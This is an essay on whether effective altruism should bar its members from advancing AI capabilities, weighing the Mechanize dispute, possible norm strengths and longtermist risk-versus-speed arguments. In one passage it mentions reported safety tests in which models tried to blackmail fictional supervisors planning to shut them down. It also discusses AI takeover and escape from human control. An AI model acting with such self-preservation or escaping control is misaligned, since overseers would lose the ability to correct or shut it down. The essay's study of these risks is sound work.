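# Should effective altruism refuse to advance AI capabilities?

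## The question and the terms it uses

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and acts on the answer. Many of its members think that faster progress in artificial intelligence makes a catastrophe for humanity more likely. Yet people with ties to the movement start, fund and work for companies that speed up that progress. Some effective altruists want the movement to refuse any part in advancing AI. Others think such a rule would be a mistake, or would rather let each person decide.

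The dispute took its present form in April 2025 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Three employees of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The day after the announcement, one forum member feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with EA connections start a company that ends up making AI more capable instead of protecting anyone. Another thought it "broadly bad" that alumni of a safety-focused organisation would do this.

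A commenter disagreed with nearly all of it. In this commenter's view, Epoch had never been a safety organisation; it tried to understand what was happening in AI and took no side. The founders of Mechanize did not find the case for AI risk strong, and they thought much would be lost by "leaving abundance on the table". Economists would call this an opportunity cost, because if powerful AI arrives later, people wait longer for whatever cures and wealth it brings, and some die waiting. The commenter, who was also growing more sceptical of AI risk, saw no sense in making a clampdown on "doing anything to progress AI" into "a hill for EA to die on". The commenter added that EA had less of an orthodoxy on AI than people supposed, or else the people who disagreed with it had stopped being effective altruists.

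Matthew Barnett, one of the three founders, made the argument himself in a comment on *casebash's shortform*, a thread of brief posts by another forum user. He wrote that faster AI development will bring large medical, technological and economic gains to people alive today sooner, "without predictably causing long-term harms" that would cancel out those gains. The word "predictably" means that Barnett does not have to show that advanced AI is safe, only that nobody can foresee faster development doing more long-term harm than immediate good. Forum users voted the comment below zero, and one unpersuaded reader asked them to stop because the defence deserved a hearing.

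Some people who disliked the new company did not want a rule against it. One participant in the April argument thought the community could go wrong either by closing itself to criticism of its assumptions about AI risk or by becoming so tolerant that it stopped condemning people who adopt a contrarian view too confidently and then act on it in damaging ways. The same participant thought that people who have benefited from AI safety money and reputation might owe the community some restraint, though not as an absolute obligation.

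### The movement

An AFP explainer published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026 traces effective altruism's ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance should make no difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. Earlier evaluators had looked at measures such as overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global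 catastrophic risk. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on the movement's website, plays down any such list and presents effective altruism as a way of asking how to do the most good with what one has.

AI came in through the last of Chappell's causes, by two routes. One was longtermism, the view that helping future generations is among the most important things anyone can do, because far more people may live in the future than have ever lived. The other was rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning in the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated early surveys of the movement. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of effective altruists had changed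 their main cause since joining. Most of these had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it. EA has no leader, no spokesperson and no test for admission, so no one could expel a member for breaking a rule about AI. Such a rule would have to work through funding, hiring and reputation.

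### Capabilities, safety and existential risk

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it sooner. A clear case is the plan of Mechanize, a company that set out to build simulated workplaces where an AI system attempts the tasks a person does at a job. A scoring procedure marks each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. If the plan works, the system gets better at long, messy tasks, which Mechanize said existing models could not do reliably. One forum commenter complained that the word "capabilities" lumps unlike things together, since a stronger chess program does not endanger humanity. That seems right, but the dispute is about general systems and the tools and data that improve them, and hardly anyone in it objects to chess programs.

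Safety work is work meant mainly to make AI systems less likely to cause catastrophe. For example, researchers might place a model in a simulated office, let it learn that a supervisor intends to shut it down, and watch what it does. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in such simulations. Researchers who see this behaviour in a test can look for its cause before anyone gives the model real power.

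These two definitions overlap because one classifies work by its effect and the other by its aim. For example, a researcher may develop a way to make models follow instructions more faithfully because she fears what an unfaithful model would do. Her employer may then find that the more obedient model sells better and spend the proceeds on training a larger one. Her aim was safety, but much of the effect may be to advance capabilities, so a rule against capabilities work has to specify whether it covers work like hers.

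A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. Examples include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such companies employ people for both kinds of work, often on the same models. Under its announced plan, Mechanize would do capabilities work by making training material and tests for AI models, but it would not be a frontier company because it would not need to train a leading model itself. A norm that effective altruists should avoid only the frontier companies would therefore not cover Mechanize, the case that started the argument.

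Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, because the loss must be permanent. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn would be one, even if everybody survived its arrival. The most relevant example here is an AI system far more capable than people that permanently escapes their control. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that danger, told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that people overrate the risk of an AI takeover, and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

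### Two questions that people run together

The question is whether effective altruism, as a movement, should forbid its members to speed AI up. The refusal norm is the rule that effective altruists should not do capabilities work, fund it or found companies for it. Whether AI should develop more slowly is a separate question about the pace of the whole field, and governments and the large companies, preferably acting together, are best placed to act on the answer.

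Even if faster AI is dangerous, the case for refusal needs three more premises. First, refusal by effective altruists would have to slow AI noticeably or do some other good, such as keeping the movement's warnings credible. Second, that good would have to outweigh whatever members could achieve by taking jobs that advance capabilities. Third, a general rule would have to work better than letting people judge each case, which is far from obvious when the cases range from running a frontier company to writing a benchmark.

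The position of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, roughly fits a yes to the first question and a no to the second. According to The Standard's explainer, he published a long essay in September 2026 arguing that AI's mounting risks warranted a slowdown, yet he heads a company that trains frontier models. A driver can similarly want a lower speed limit and keep up with the traffic until there is one. The fit is only rough because Amodei says that he is not part of effective altruism, so a rule for its members would not bind him. He also has a large stake in the company's success, and a critic may well suspect that this shapes his argument. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the two answers inconsistent.

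One participant in the April 2025 argument, who had no company to defend, distinguished being wrong about AI from betraying the community. The people under criticism might be mistaken about AI, this participant wrote, and mistaken people can do bad things, but betrayal requires a broken commitment, and the participant had seen no convincing evidence of one. The participant also suggested a way to test the charge. Someone who broke a promise to the community in order to slow AI down would have betrayed it just as much, so if only people who speed AI up are accused of betrayal, the complaint is really about AI policy.

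Conversely, someone might believe that nothing will slow AI, or that its present pace is fine, and still want effective altruists to refuse to advance its capabilities. One reason is that regulators and the public may put less trust in warnings about AI from people whose friends sell it.

### Why the question presses in late 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic and warned in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post got more than 100 million views, and Amodei's essay followed within days. Members of the Trump administration, which wants faster AI development, responded by blaming effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*; Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

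Many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes. They went because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky, who helped to start GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The public hears that effective altruists want to stop AI, but some of the movement's own members worry that it has helped to build the leading AI companies.

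The movement has no leader to state its position on this, so outsiders get different answers from different people. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit and attended the movement's conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP in the Khaleej Times article that its values "can be interpreted differently" and that members should embrace the differences. A refusal norm would settle one of those differences for all effective altruists, including those who already work at the companies.

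## What it would mean to make refusal a core commitment

How much a refusal norm would settle depends on how firmly it binds people. Effective altruists could treat "don't do capabilities work" as career advice, or turn people away from conferences for ignoring it. Three imaginary people help show the difference. An engineer has a job offer from a frontier AI company to make its models better at long tasks. A grantmaker has a proposal from a start-up that would sell training data to such companies. A conference organiser has an application from a man who already does the job the engineer is considering.

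### Four strengths the norm could have

In its weakest form, refusal is a current best judgement. Effective altruists who have looked into the matter think capabilities work usually does harm, and they say so, just as they say that donating to an opera house does less good than buying malaria nets. The engineer should weigh that advice with everything else she knows, and if she disagrees, she doesn't have to explain why. The grantmaker will probably turn the start-up down because he expects it to do harm, but no rule requires him to. The organiser might schedule a talk on the dangers of the work, and he judges the applicant by the same standards as everyone else.

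A default is firmer, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it. The engineer should decline unless she has a good reason to accept. "I might have influence there one day" probably would not be enough, since nearly every applicant could say it and the default would then rule out nothing. A written promise that she could block an unsafe release might be. The grantmaker can still fund the start-up if he can defend the exception, and he can attach conditions. In the April 2025 argument about Mechanize, one commenter thought that funders with doubts about a grantee's outlook could have asked for more information or a guarantee beforehand. The organiser asks the applicant why he took the job and admits him if the answer is plausible.

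A side constraint is a rule that good consequences do not override. Most people accept one against killing, so they think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. If refusal is a side constraint, the engineer must decline even if she has good reason to think she would persuade the company to delay a dangerous model and would slow AI down on balance. The grantmaker must reject the start-up even if its founders promise all their profits to safety research. The organiser may still admit the applicant, because the constraint governs the organiser's own conduct and talking to someone is not capabilities work. But he probably could not rent a recruiting stall to the applicant's employer.

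A condition of good standing determines how other people respond to a breach. If the engineer takes the job, she loses her claim on the movement's grants, conferences and jobs. The grantmaker has to consider what applicants do elsewhere as well as the project they propose. The organiser turns the man away. This differs in kind from a side constraint. A political party can expel a member for campaigning for a rival without thinking it immoral, and a church can teach that lying is always wrong without expelling members who lie. Effective altruists could likewise believe that capabilities work is always wrong and still welcome the people who do it, or think it merely unwise and exclude them to protect the movement's reputation.

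Refusal would be a core commitment in the full sense only if good standing in the movement depended on it. Even then, the movement would have to choose between penalising people for breaking the norm and penalising them for disagreeing with it. Suppose the engineer takes the job for the salary and admits that she shouldn't have. She has broken the norm but still accepts it, whereas Matthew Barnett of Mechanize rejects it because he thinks faster AI is good. If the commitment partly defined the movement, Barnett would be at odds with the movement, while the engineer might still have a place in it, although she might do more than he does to speed AI up.

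### Whether effective altruism has room for it

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, describes effective altruism as two projects: working out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the findings. As a working assumption, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition imposes no duties, because MacAskill wanted people with many different moral views to be able to take up the project. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 70% preferred a definition without moral claims and 20% preferred one with them.

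Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, made a similar point in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. She describes effective altruism as the question of how a person can do the most good with the resources available, unlike feminism, which answers the question of whether men and women should be equal. She calls the causes that effective altruists favour at any time "best guesses, not core ideas".

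The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* follows the same plan. It lists four principles:

- scope sensitivity, which means giving more weight to actions that help more individuals
- impartiality between those who are near and those who are far away in space or time
- a "scout mindset", or trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas
- recognition of tradeoffs, because time and money run out

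The Centre promotes these over any conclusions because it is more confident in them than in most or all of the projects people in the movement pursue.

The argument against making refusal part of the core follows from these accounts. Whether capabilities work does more harm than good depends on facts, such as how likely advanced AI is to escape human control and how much one more engineer speeds up its development. Informed people who care equally about everyone disagree about those facts. A movement that made refusal part of its core would settle a question that its own method requires members to keep checking. It would also lose the people most likely to notice if evidence later turned against the norm.

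Responding to critics who said effective altruists neglect political change, MacAskill allowed that a campaign to ban the purchase of natural resources from dictatorships might do more good than anything the movement was doing. But he called that "an in-house dispute" about how to do good. By the same standard, Barnett and his critics are having an in-house dispute about AI. Barnett's emphasis on people alive today does not obviously put him outside MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which allows different views about the value of future people.

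A current best judgement passes this test easily, because the movement could hardly act without such judgements. But they can have more influence than anyone intends. Effective altruists used to advise students fairly bluntly against becoming doctors. One forum user knew a medical student who read the advice, expected people to judge her choice, and was much less involved in the community than she might have been, though she kept donating. In a movement without formal membership, a judgement that nearly everyone shares can start to work like a condition of good standing, even if nobody calls it one.

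A default also passes, as long as people can override it in practice. The movement's conferences already do something close to this. Zach Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, writes that admission to EA Global, the main conference series, depends partly on how well applicants understand the movement's principles and put them into practice. People with unusual causes can get in if they make a case for the impact of their work. An organiser could ask a capabilities researcher to make the same kind of case.

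A side constraint against capabilities work is harder to fit into effective altruism. MacAskill says effective altruists are open to any means that breaks no side constraint, and he describes a strong norm in the community against reasoning that the end justifies the means. So effective altruism allows constraints, but it takes them from ordinary morality, and his clearest example of breaking one is violating someone's rights. The most promising basis for saying that capabilities work does this seems to be one forum commenter's suggestion that people who work in AI may impose serious risks on others who never agreed to bear them.

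But driving a car also imposes risks on strangers, so a constraint against imposing risk needs a threshold. To know whether a job at an AI company crosses it, the engineer has to estimate how much danger her work adds, which is what people disagree about. A constraint against lying avoids this problem because people generally know when they are lying.

Refusal fits effective altruism worst as a condition of good standing. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* says the only ethical position effective altruism requires is a belief that helping others is important. The Centre does not keep a register of affiliated organisations. Robinson has written that "EA is not AI safety", and that he wants a community in which people with the same principles can reach different conclusions. If the community turned people away for reaching the wrong conclusion about AI, it would have to give up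 some of this openness.

### The reply that effective altruism already has firm commitments

Defenders of a refusal norm can answer that effective altruism was never as open as calling it a question suggests. MacAskill himself rejects the idea that it can accept any view of the good, because white supremacists could then count as effective altruists. A commenter told Toner that her question came with a method, which included impartiality, open-mindedness and humility about one's conclusions. She agreed and said she would include these in any rewrite.

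According to Critiques of EA's *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023), James Fodor's *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question* argues that the community favours certain questions and theoretical frameworks, and may therefore overlook other causes and other ways of doing good. If Fodor is right, effective altruists cannot reject a refusal norm on the grounds that they have no fixed ideas. But his argument gives the norm itself little support, because adding another fixed idea would hardly help a community that overlooks alternatives.

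Honesty is a better precedent. An earlier statement of principles, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?*, commits the community to being honest and trustworthy, and to following the rules of good conduct that let communities thrive. It does so partly because trust, cooperation and accurate information are essential to doing good, so the movement has already based a firm commitment partly on an empirical claim. A commitment can also be binding without being what makes effective altruism distinctive. The Centre's current list of four principles omits honesty, but presumably nobody takes that as permission to lie.

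Avoiding grave harm could be a commitment of this sort. Most effective altruists would surely accept that nobody should knowingly put humanity in serious danger for the sake of a project they find exciting. But Barnett could accept this too, because he denies that faster AI creates such danger. Avoiding grave harm requires refusing capabilities work only if that work causes grave harm, which is contested. The precedent of honesty doesn't help settle this, because the case for honesty rests on the usefulness of trust, which hardly anyone disputes.

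A movement can build an empirical answer into its rules if agreement on it is strong enough. Doctors once bled patients for fevers, but a medical association today would not leave that to each member's judgement. It is unclear how strong the agreement must be, but it need not be unanimous. In the 2015 survey, 52.5% of leaders wanted impartiality and a focus on wellbeing in the definition of effective altruism and 25% did not, and MacAskill thought that was enough support to include them. A refusal norm with that much support among informed members would have a better claim to be a core commitment than it has as the opinion of one faction. It would still rest on evidence about a technology that changes from month to month, so members would need some way to repeal it.

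A commitment to refusal would also need somebody to adopt it. The Centre for Effective Altruism invited organisations and prominent individuals to support its earlier principles. Supporters included Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns against building superintelligent AI, and Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic. Both could sign a statement about evidence and honesty, but it is hard to imagine a refusal norm that both would sign today.

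A funder can avoid much of this trouble by acting alone. Robinson writes that he would probably feel it was wrong to spend money from a funder's catastrophic risks team on a conference purely about animal welfare, because the funder gave it for a different purpose. A grantmaker whose donors gave money to reduce risks from AI can turn the start-up down for the same reason, whatever the rest of the movement thinks about capabilities work.

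### What would count as capabilities work

Any version of the norm has to specify which work it covers. Taken literally, the definition of capabilities work includes even the harmless chess program. The program is less clearly harmless if the programmer finds a method that works outside chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi with one general technique, and people worried about powerful AI had more reason to pay attention to that technique than to how well the system played chess.

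A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. Its author may want to warn governments how fast the models are improving. But a company can also use automatically scored tasks to train a model, and Mechanize's founding announcement listed both benchmarks and training data among its products. So whether the author did capabilities work may depend on what someone else does with the benchmark later. Before starting, the author can at least ask who is paying and who will see the answers. These questions became an issue at Epoch AI over a benchmark that OpenAI had funded.

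Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case because the movement takes some credit for it. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and training adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores more highly. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists the promotion of RLHF as a safety technique among the achievements of people inspired by effective altruism. RLHF also helped turn programs that only continued a piece of text into assistants that people would pay for, such as ChatGPT. If its commercial effect was larger than its safety effect, some of the movement's best-known safety work was capabilities work, whatever its aim. Finding out would require knowing what companies would have done without RLHF, which nobody can observe.

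Interpretability research, which studies how the inside of a model produces its outputs, looks safer. It might reveal that a model is concealing something from its users, but it might also show engineers which parts of a model contribute nothing, so that they can build the next one more cheaply. Under a sensible norm, researchers would probably be free to do this work but would be asked to think carefully before publishing results that could make models cheaper to build.

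Some people advance AI without doing any research. A saleswoman at a frontier company wins contracts that pay for training runs, and she may speed up the next model more than a junior engineer does. A customer with a monthly subscription also contributes, but too little to matter. If the norm covered subscribers, many of its supporters would break it, since they use these products at work. An investor who joins a start-up's first funding round may determine whether the company exists, whereas someone who buys shares on the stock market usually pays another shareholder, and the company gets nothing directly.

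How much these puzzles matter depends on how strong the norm is. A vague category is enough for the engineer if she only wants advice, but the organiser who has to exclude people needs a boundary he can apply to a stranger's application without predicting the effects of the stranger's work. His easiest test is the applicant's employer, but that would exclude safety researchers at Anthropic and admit the staff of Mechanize.

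### A narrower rule

An investor in Mechanize, who disclosed the stake, complained in the April 2025 argument that people draw too simple a line between "capabilities" and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The investor worried far more about "geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that outthink human experts, than about AI that does ordinary economic work. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers everything from chess engines to superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a rule limited to specified dangerous capabilities.

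Two narrower rules are possible. One would cover only work that advances the most capable general models. The other would cover only work on automating AI research itself, on the theory that AI systems which improve their successors could leave human oversight behind. Applied to the borderline cases, they give roughly these results:

| Case | Don't advance frontier general models | Don't automate AI research |
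|---|---|---|
| Better chess engine | Allowed | Allowed |
| Benchmark later used for training | Forbidden if the author could foresee that use at a frontier company | Forbidden if the tasks are AI research and the author could foresee that use |
| RLHF | Doubtful for frontier models | Allowed |
| Interpretability | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Sales at a frontier company | Doubtful, since sales pay for training | Doubtful if the company is automating its research |
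| Subscription | Allowed | Allowed |
| Investment | New money for a frontier company forbidden | New money for automating AI research forbidden |

Most of the silly results disappear, but some doubtful cases remain. The hardest is Mechanize, which started the argument. It said that it wanted to automate ordinary jobs, so by its own description a rule against automating AI research would not apply to it. Another commenter doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also bringing companies much closer to superhuman AI researchers. That seems plausible, because research is a job too, and a model that could reliably carry out long office tasks would also be better at running experiments. Deciding whether the rule covers Mechanize therefore requires an estimate of how far skill at office work carries over to research.

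The term "frontier" raises a different problem, because the frontier moves. An engineer who helps a lagging company catch up does not build anything more capable than what already exists, but she does add a competitor, which may cause the leading companies to move faster. A rule against work on only the most capable model would not cover her work. Extending the rule to every company near the frontier would require someone to keep a list of those companies.

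### MacAskill's proposal for an age of advanced AI

In his October 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argued that effective altruists should expand their work on AI and try to make the whole transition to a society with AGI go well, while continuing their work on causes such as global health and animal welfare. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The expanded work would include preventing an AI takeover, but also addressing the character that companies give their models, the welfare of AI systems that might have experiences, the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the use of AI to help people reason and make decisions.

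The proposal strengthens the case for some norm about capabilities. If the movement's task is to make the AI transition go well, and faster progress makes that harder, then a member who speeds up AI is working against the movement. In a movement concerned mainly with malaria nets, that member's work would only be unrelated to the shared task.

A blanket refusal would still hinder the proposal. Companies shape a model's character during training, so people who want to influence it need to work with or inside those companies. Someone who builds an AI system to help governments reason better is deliberately making AI more capable in a way that MacAskill thinks the world needs. A narrow default against advancing frontier models or automating AI research, with exceptions that people have to defend, would allow most of this work. It would also let a donor who cares only about malaria have no opinion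 about AI.

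## Arguments from the long-term future

Effective altruists who want the AI transition to go well need some idea of how much a safer transition is worth compared with an earlier one. Many of them answer by counting people who do not exist yet. On the impersonal view, people who may or may not come to exist count in deciding what is best. If everyone died painlessly tonight, the loss on this view would include all the people who would otherwise have lived later, as well as the eight billion dead. The best-known argument for putting safety before speed depends on those later people, although it begins as an argument for hurrying.

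### Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument about space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before anyone founded a frontier AI company. He asks what humanity loses by settling the stars later than it could. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people, which makes room for 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds, then every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives. Minds running on computers would need less room. Bostrom estimates that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. On those figures, the loss is around 10²⁹ lives a second.

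So far this looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. But humanity might also never settle the stars at all, and Bostrom compares the two losses. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good in each of them. A delay of one year loses one year of it. A cut of one percentage point in existential risk adds one point to the chance of getting all of it:

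0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million" years, because galaxies last for billions of years. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in a billion. He concludes that utilitarians who want to maximize total wellbeing can simplify their aim to "Minimize existential risk!"

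The argument hardly depends on the exact numbers, but it does depend on future lives being worth living and on more such lives being better than fewer. It also depends on people caring about the distant future nearly as much as the present. If someone values each year 1% less than the year before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred present years, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds under some discounting, but it clearly doesn't hold at 1% a year.

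Even if safety matters far more than speed, going slower isn't necessarily safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes two ways it could be. People can learn about a technology's harms before everyone is using it, and they can develop remedies in the meantime, such as laws or safety techniques. Both depend on somebody using the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a ceiling on AI risk and finds that when safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. This happens because development has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that humanity spends many more months in danger. The result depends on how the model scales the danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

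### When bringing progress forward adds value

People who want faster AI often point out that progress has made lives longer and richer, so more of it sooner should be good. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, found a gap in this argument. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he represents humanity's future as a curve showing how well things are going at each moment, and treats the area under the curve as its total value. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he asks how that area changes if every kind of progress jumps ahead by a year.

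If humanity had only five years left, with yearly values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total would be 15. If progress jumped ahead by a year and humanity still ended on the original date, the values would be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if the end also came a year sooner, the values would be 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

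The value of advancing progress depends on what ends humanity. Faster invention would not change when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, but it would bring forward a war fought with some future weapon or a takeover by a superintelligent AI. We can't use the historical record to work out which kind of end we face, because living standards could rise for centuries until an invention ended humanity. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

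Ord's distinction also affects Bostrom's calculation. A year's delay shortens the settled future by a year only if the end date is fixed, rather than also delayed by a year.

A good reply in favour of speed is that standing still can be dangerous too. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if a risky technology already exists, growth can reduce risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. For example, a world with nuclear weapons and no defence against them might be safer if its technology advanced quickly.

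How far this helps the case for faster AI depends on how steeply danger rises with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), say that merely doing dangerous experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, but that faster growth adds risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment. For example, a field that works twice as fast runs the same experiments in half the time. If the danger per year doubles, the total risk stays the same, but if it quadruples because rushed teams check less, the total risk doubles.

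An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), limits the main result to a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which all technology speeds up together. The result therefore doesn't cover speeding up AI while AI safety stays at its old pace. A forum user commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2020 version of the model, relayed Carl Shulman's objection that it treats the whole world as making one collective decision about how much risk to accept. AI companies compete, so each may spend less on safety than humanity as a whole would want. I therefore think growth models give good reason to doubt that stagnation is safe, but only weak reason to speed up AI in particular.

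### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

Bostrom's later answer was to treat different technologies differently. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quotes his 2014 definition of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. For example, a government might fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses while restricting research that makes viruses more contagious. It could do both without taking a view on whether science as a whole should go faster.

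The aim of having protective technology arrive before dangerous technology supports selective refusal better than blanket refusal. Suppose one effective altruist builds an AI system that designs vaccines and another builds one that designs better AI systems. Both make AI more capable, so a blanket rule forbids both. Someone with this aim would encourage the vaccine project, unless its methods also help people make new viruses, and would worry a good deal about the system that designs better AI.

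Ord argues that if speeding up everything would be bad, but speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts must be even worse than speeding up everything. A rule that covers only some work could therefore be stricter about that work than a blanket rule would be.

Dangerous technologies are hard to separate from beneficial ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that only ending all progress would hold back the dangerous ones permanently. He had seen governments try to separate military science from open science, and thought such efforts worked for perhaps five years. AI looks like a strong case for his view, since RLHF was a safety technique that also helped make chatbots worth paying for.

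But differential development doesn't require permanent separation. If a protective technology needs five more years, delaying the dangerous one by five years is enough. Von Neumann's point is a much weaker objection to a rule that tries to change which technology arrives first than to one that expects to keep a capability out of the world forever.

### Other dangers that AI might remove

Delaying AI would also delay the help it could provide. A superintelligent AI that shared human goals might stop an engineered plague or prevent a nuclear war, so McAleese asks how much risk from other sources humanity would face while it waited. He weighs that risk against the risk from AI and looks for the point where they balance.

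McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord had put the risk from AI at about 10% for the century, but that figure allowed for serious safety efforts, most of which had not happened yet. McAleese then guesses that each extra year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. By his rule, delay reduces total risk as long as each year of delay adds less than about one percentage point of risk from other sources.

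Most familiar dangers fall far short of that. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks combined. Dangers of this kind, which build up steadily the longer people are exposed to them, total about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the gain from a year of alignment research.

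New technologies are more worrying. McAleese combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made threats into a risk of about 8% this century, which is close to Ord's figure for AI. If that risk is spread evenly, it is 0.08 percentage points a year, still about a twelfth of the gain from waiting. But the risk might rise suddenly. Suppose that in 2035 somebody invents a cheap way to make pandemic viruses, adding three points of risk that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. Delaying the superintelligence from 2034 to 2036 would then remove two points of AI risk and add three from the viruses.

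McAleese's rule, if anything, slightly understates the case for delay. If a year's work raises the chance of a safe AI from 50% to 51%, the other risks in that year would have to reach about 2% to cancel the improvement, because 98% of 51% is roughly 50%. His guess that a year of research lowers AI risk by one percentage point matters much more. He made it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and called it very uncertain. If a year of research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, the gain from waiting roughly equals the risk from other new technologies.

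Waiting can also make AI more dangerous. If computer chips keep getting cheaper during the delay, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including groups too small to have a safety team. McAleese thinks slowing progress in chips as well might help. He doesn't think anyone should delay AI for centuries, because the risks from other technologies would eventually outweigh the benefit of waiting.

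On McAleese's numbers, the help AI could give in reducing risks from other technologies weakens the case for caution by limiting how long a delay should last, but on some other estimates it defeats that case. For example, someone who thinks AI carries a 1% existential risk and other new technologies carry 8% has good reason to want AI soon, even on the impersonal view, provided AI would remove most of the 8%.

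### Whether an AI civilisation would be a loss

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has a more radical objection. In a comment on the EA Forum, he put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at around 1%. One reason he gave was that vertebrates have survived every mass extinction for more than 360 million years. He also thought engineers could make AI systems as hardy as insects, able to run on sunlight or heat in places where no animal could live.

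A low probability alone does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian concerned with the long term would take even a 0.01 percentage point cut in the risk seriously, and at Bostrom's exchange rate that cut would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. More importantly, Barnett counts AIs as intelligent life, so his estimate of extinction excludes a future in which AIs kill every human and survive.

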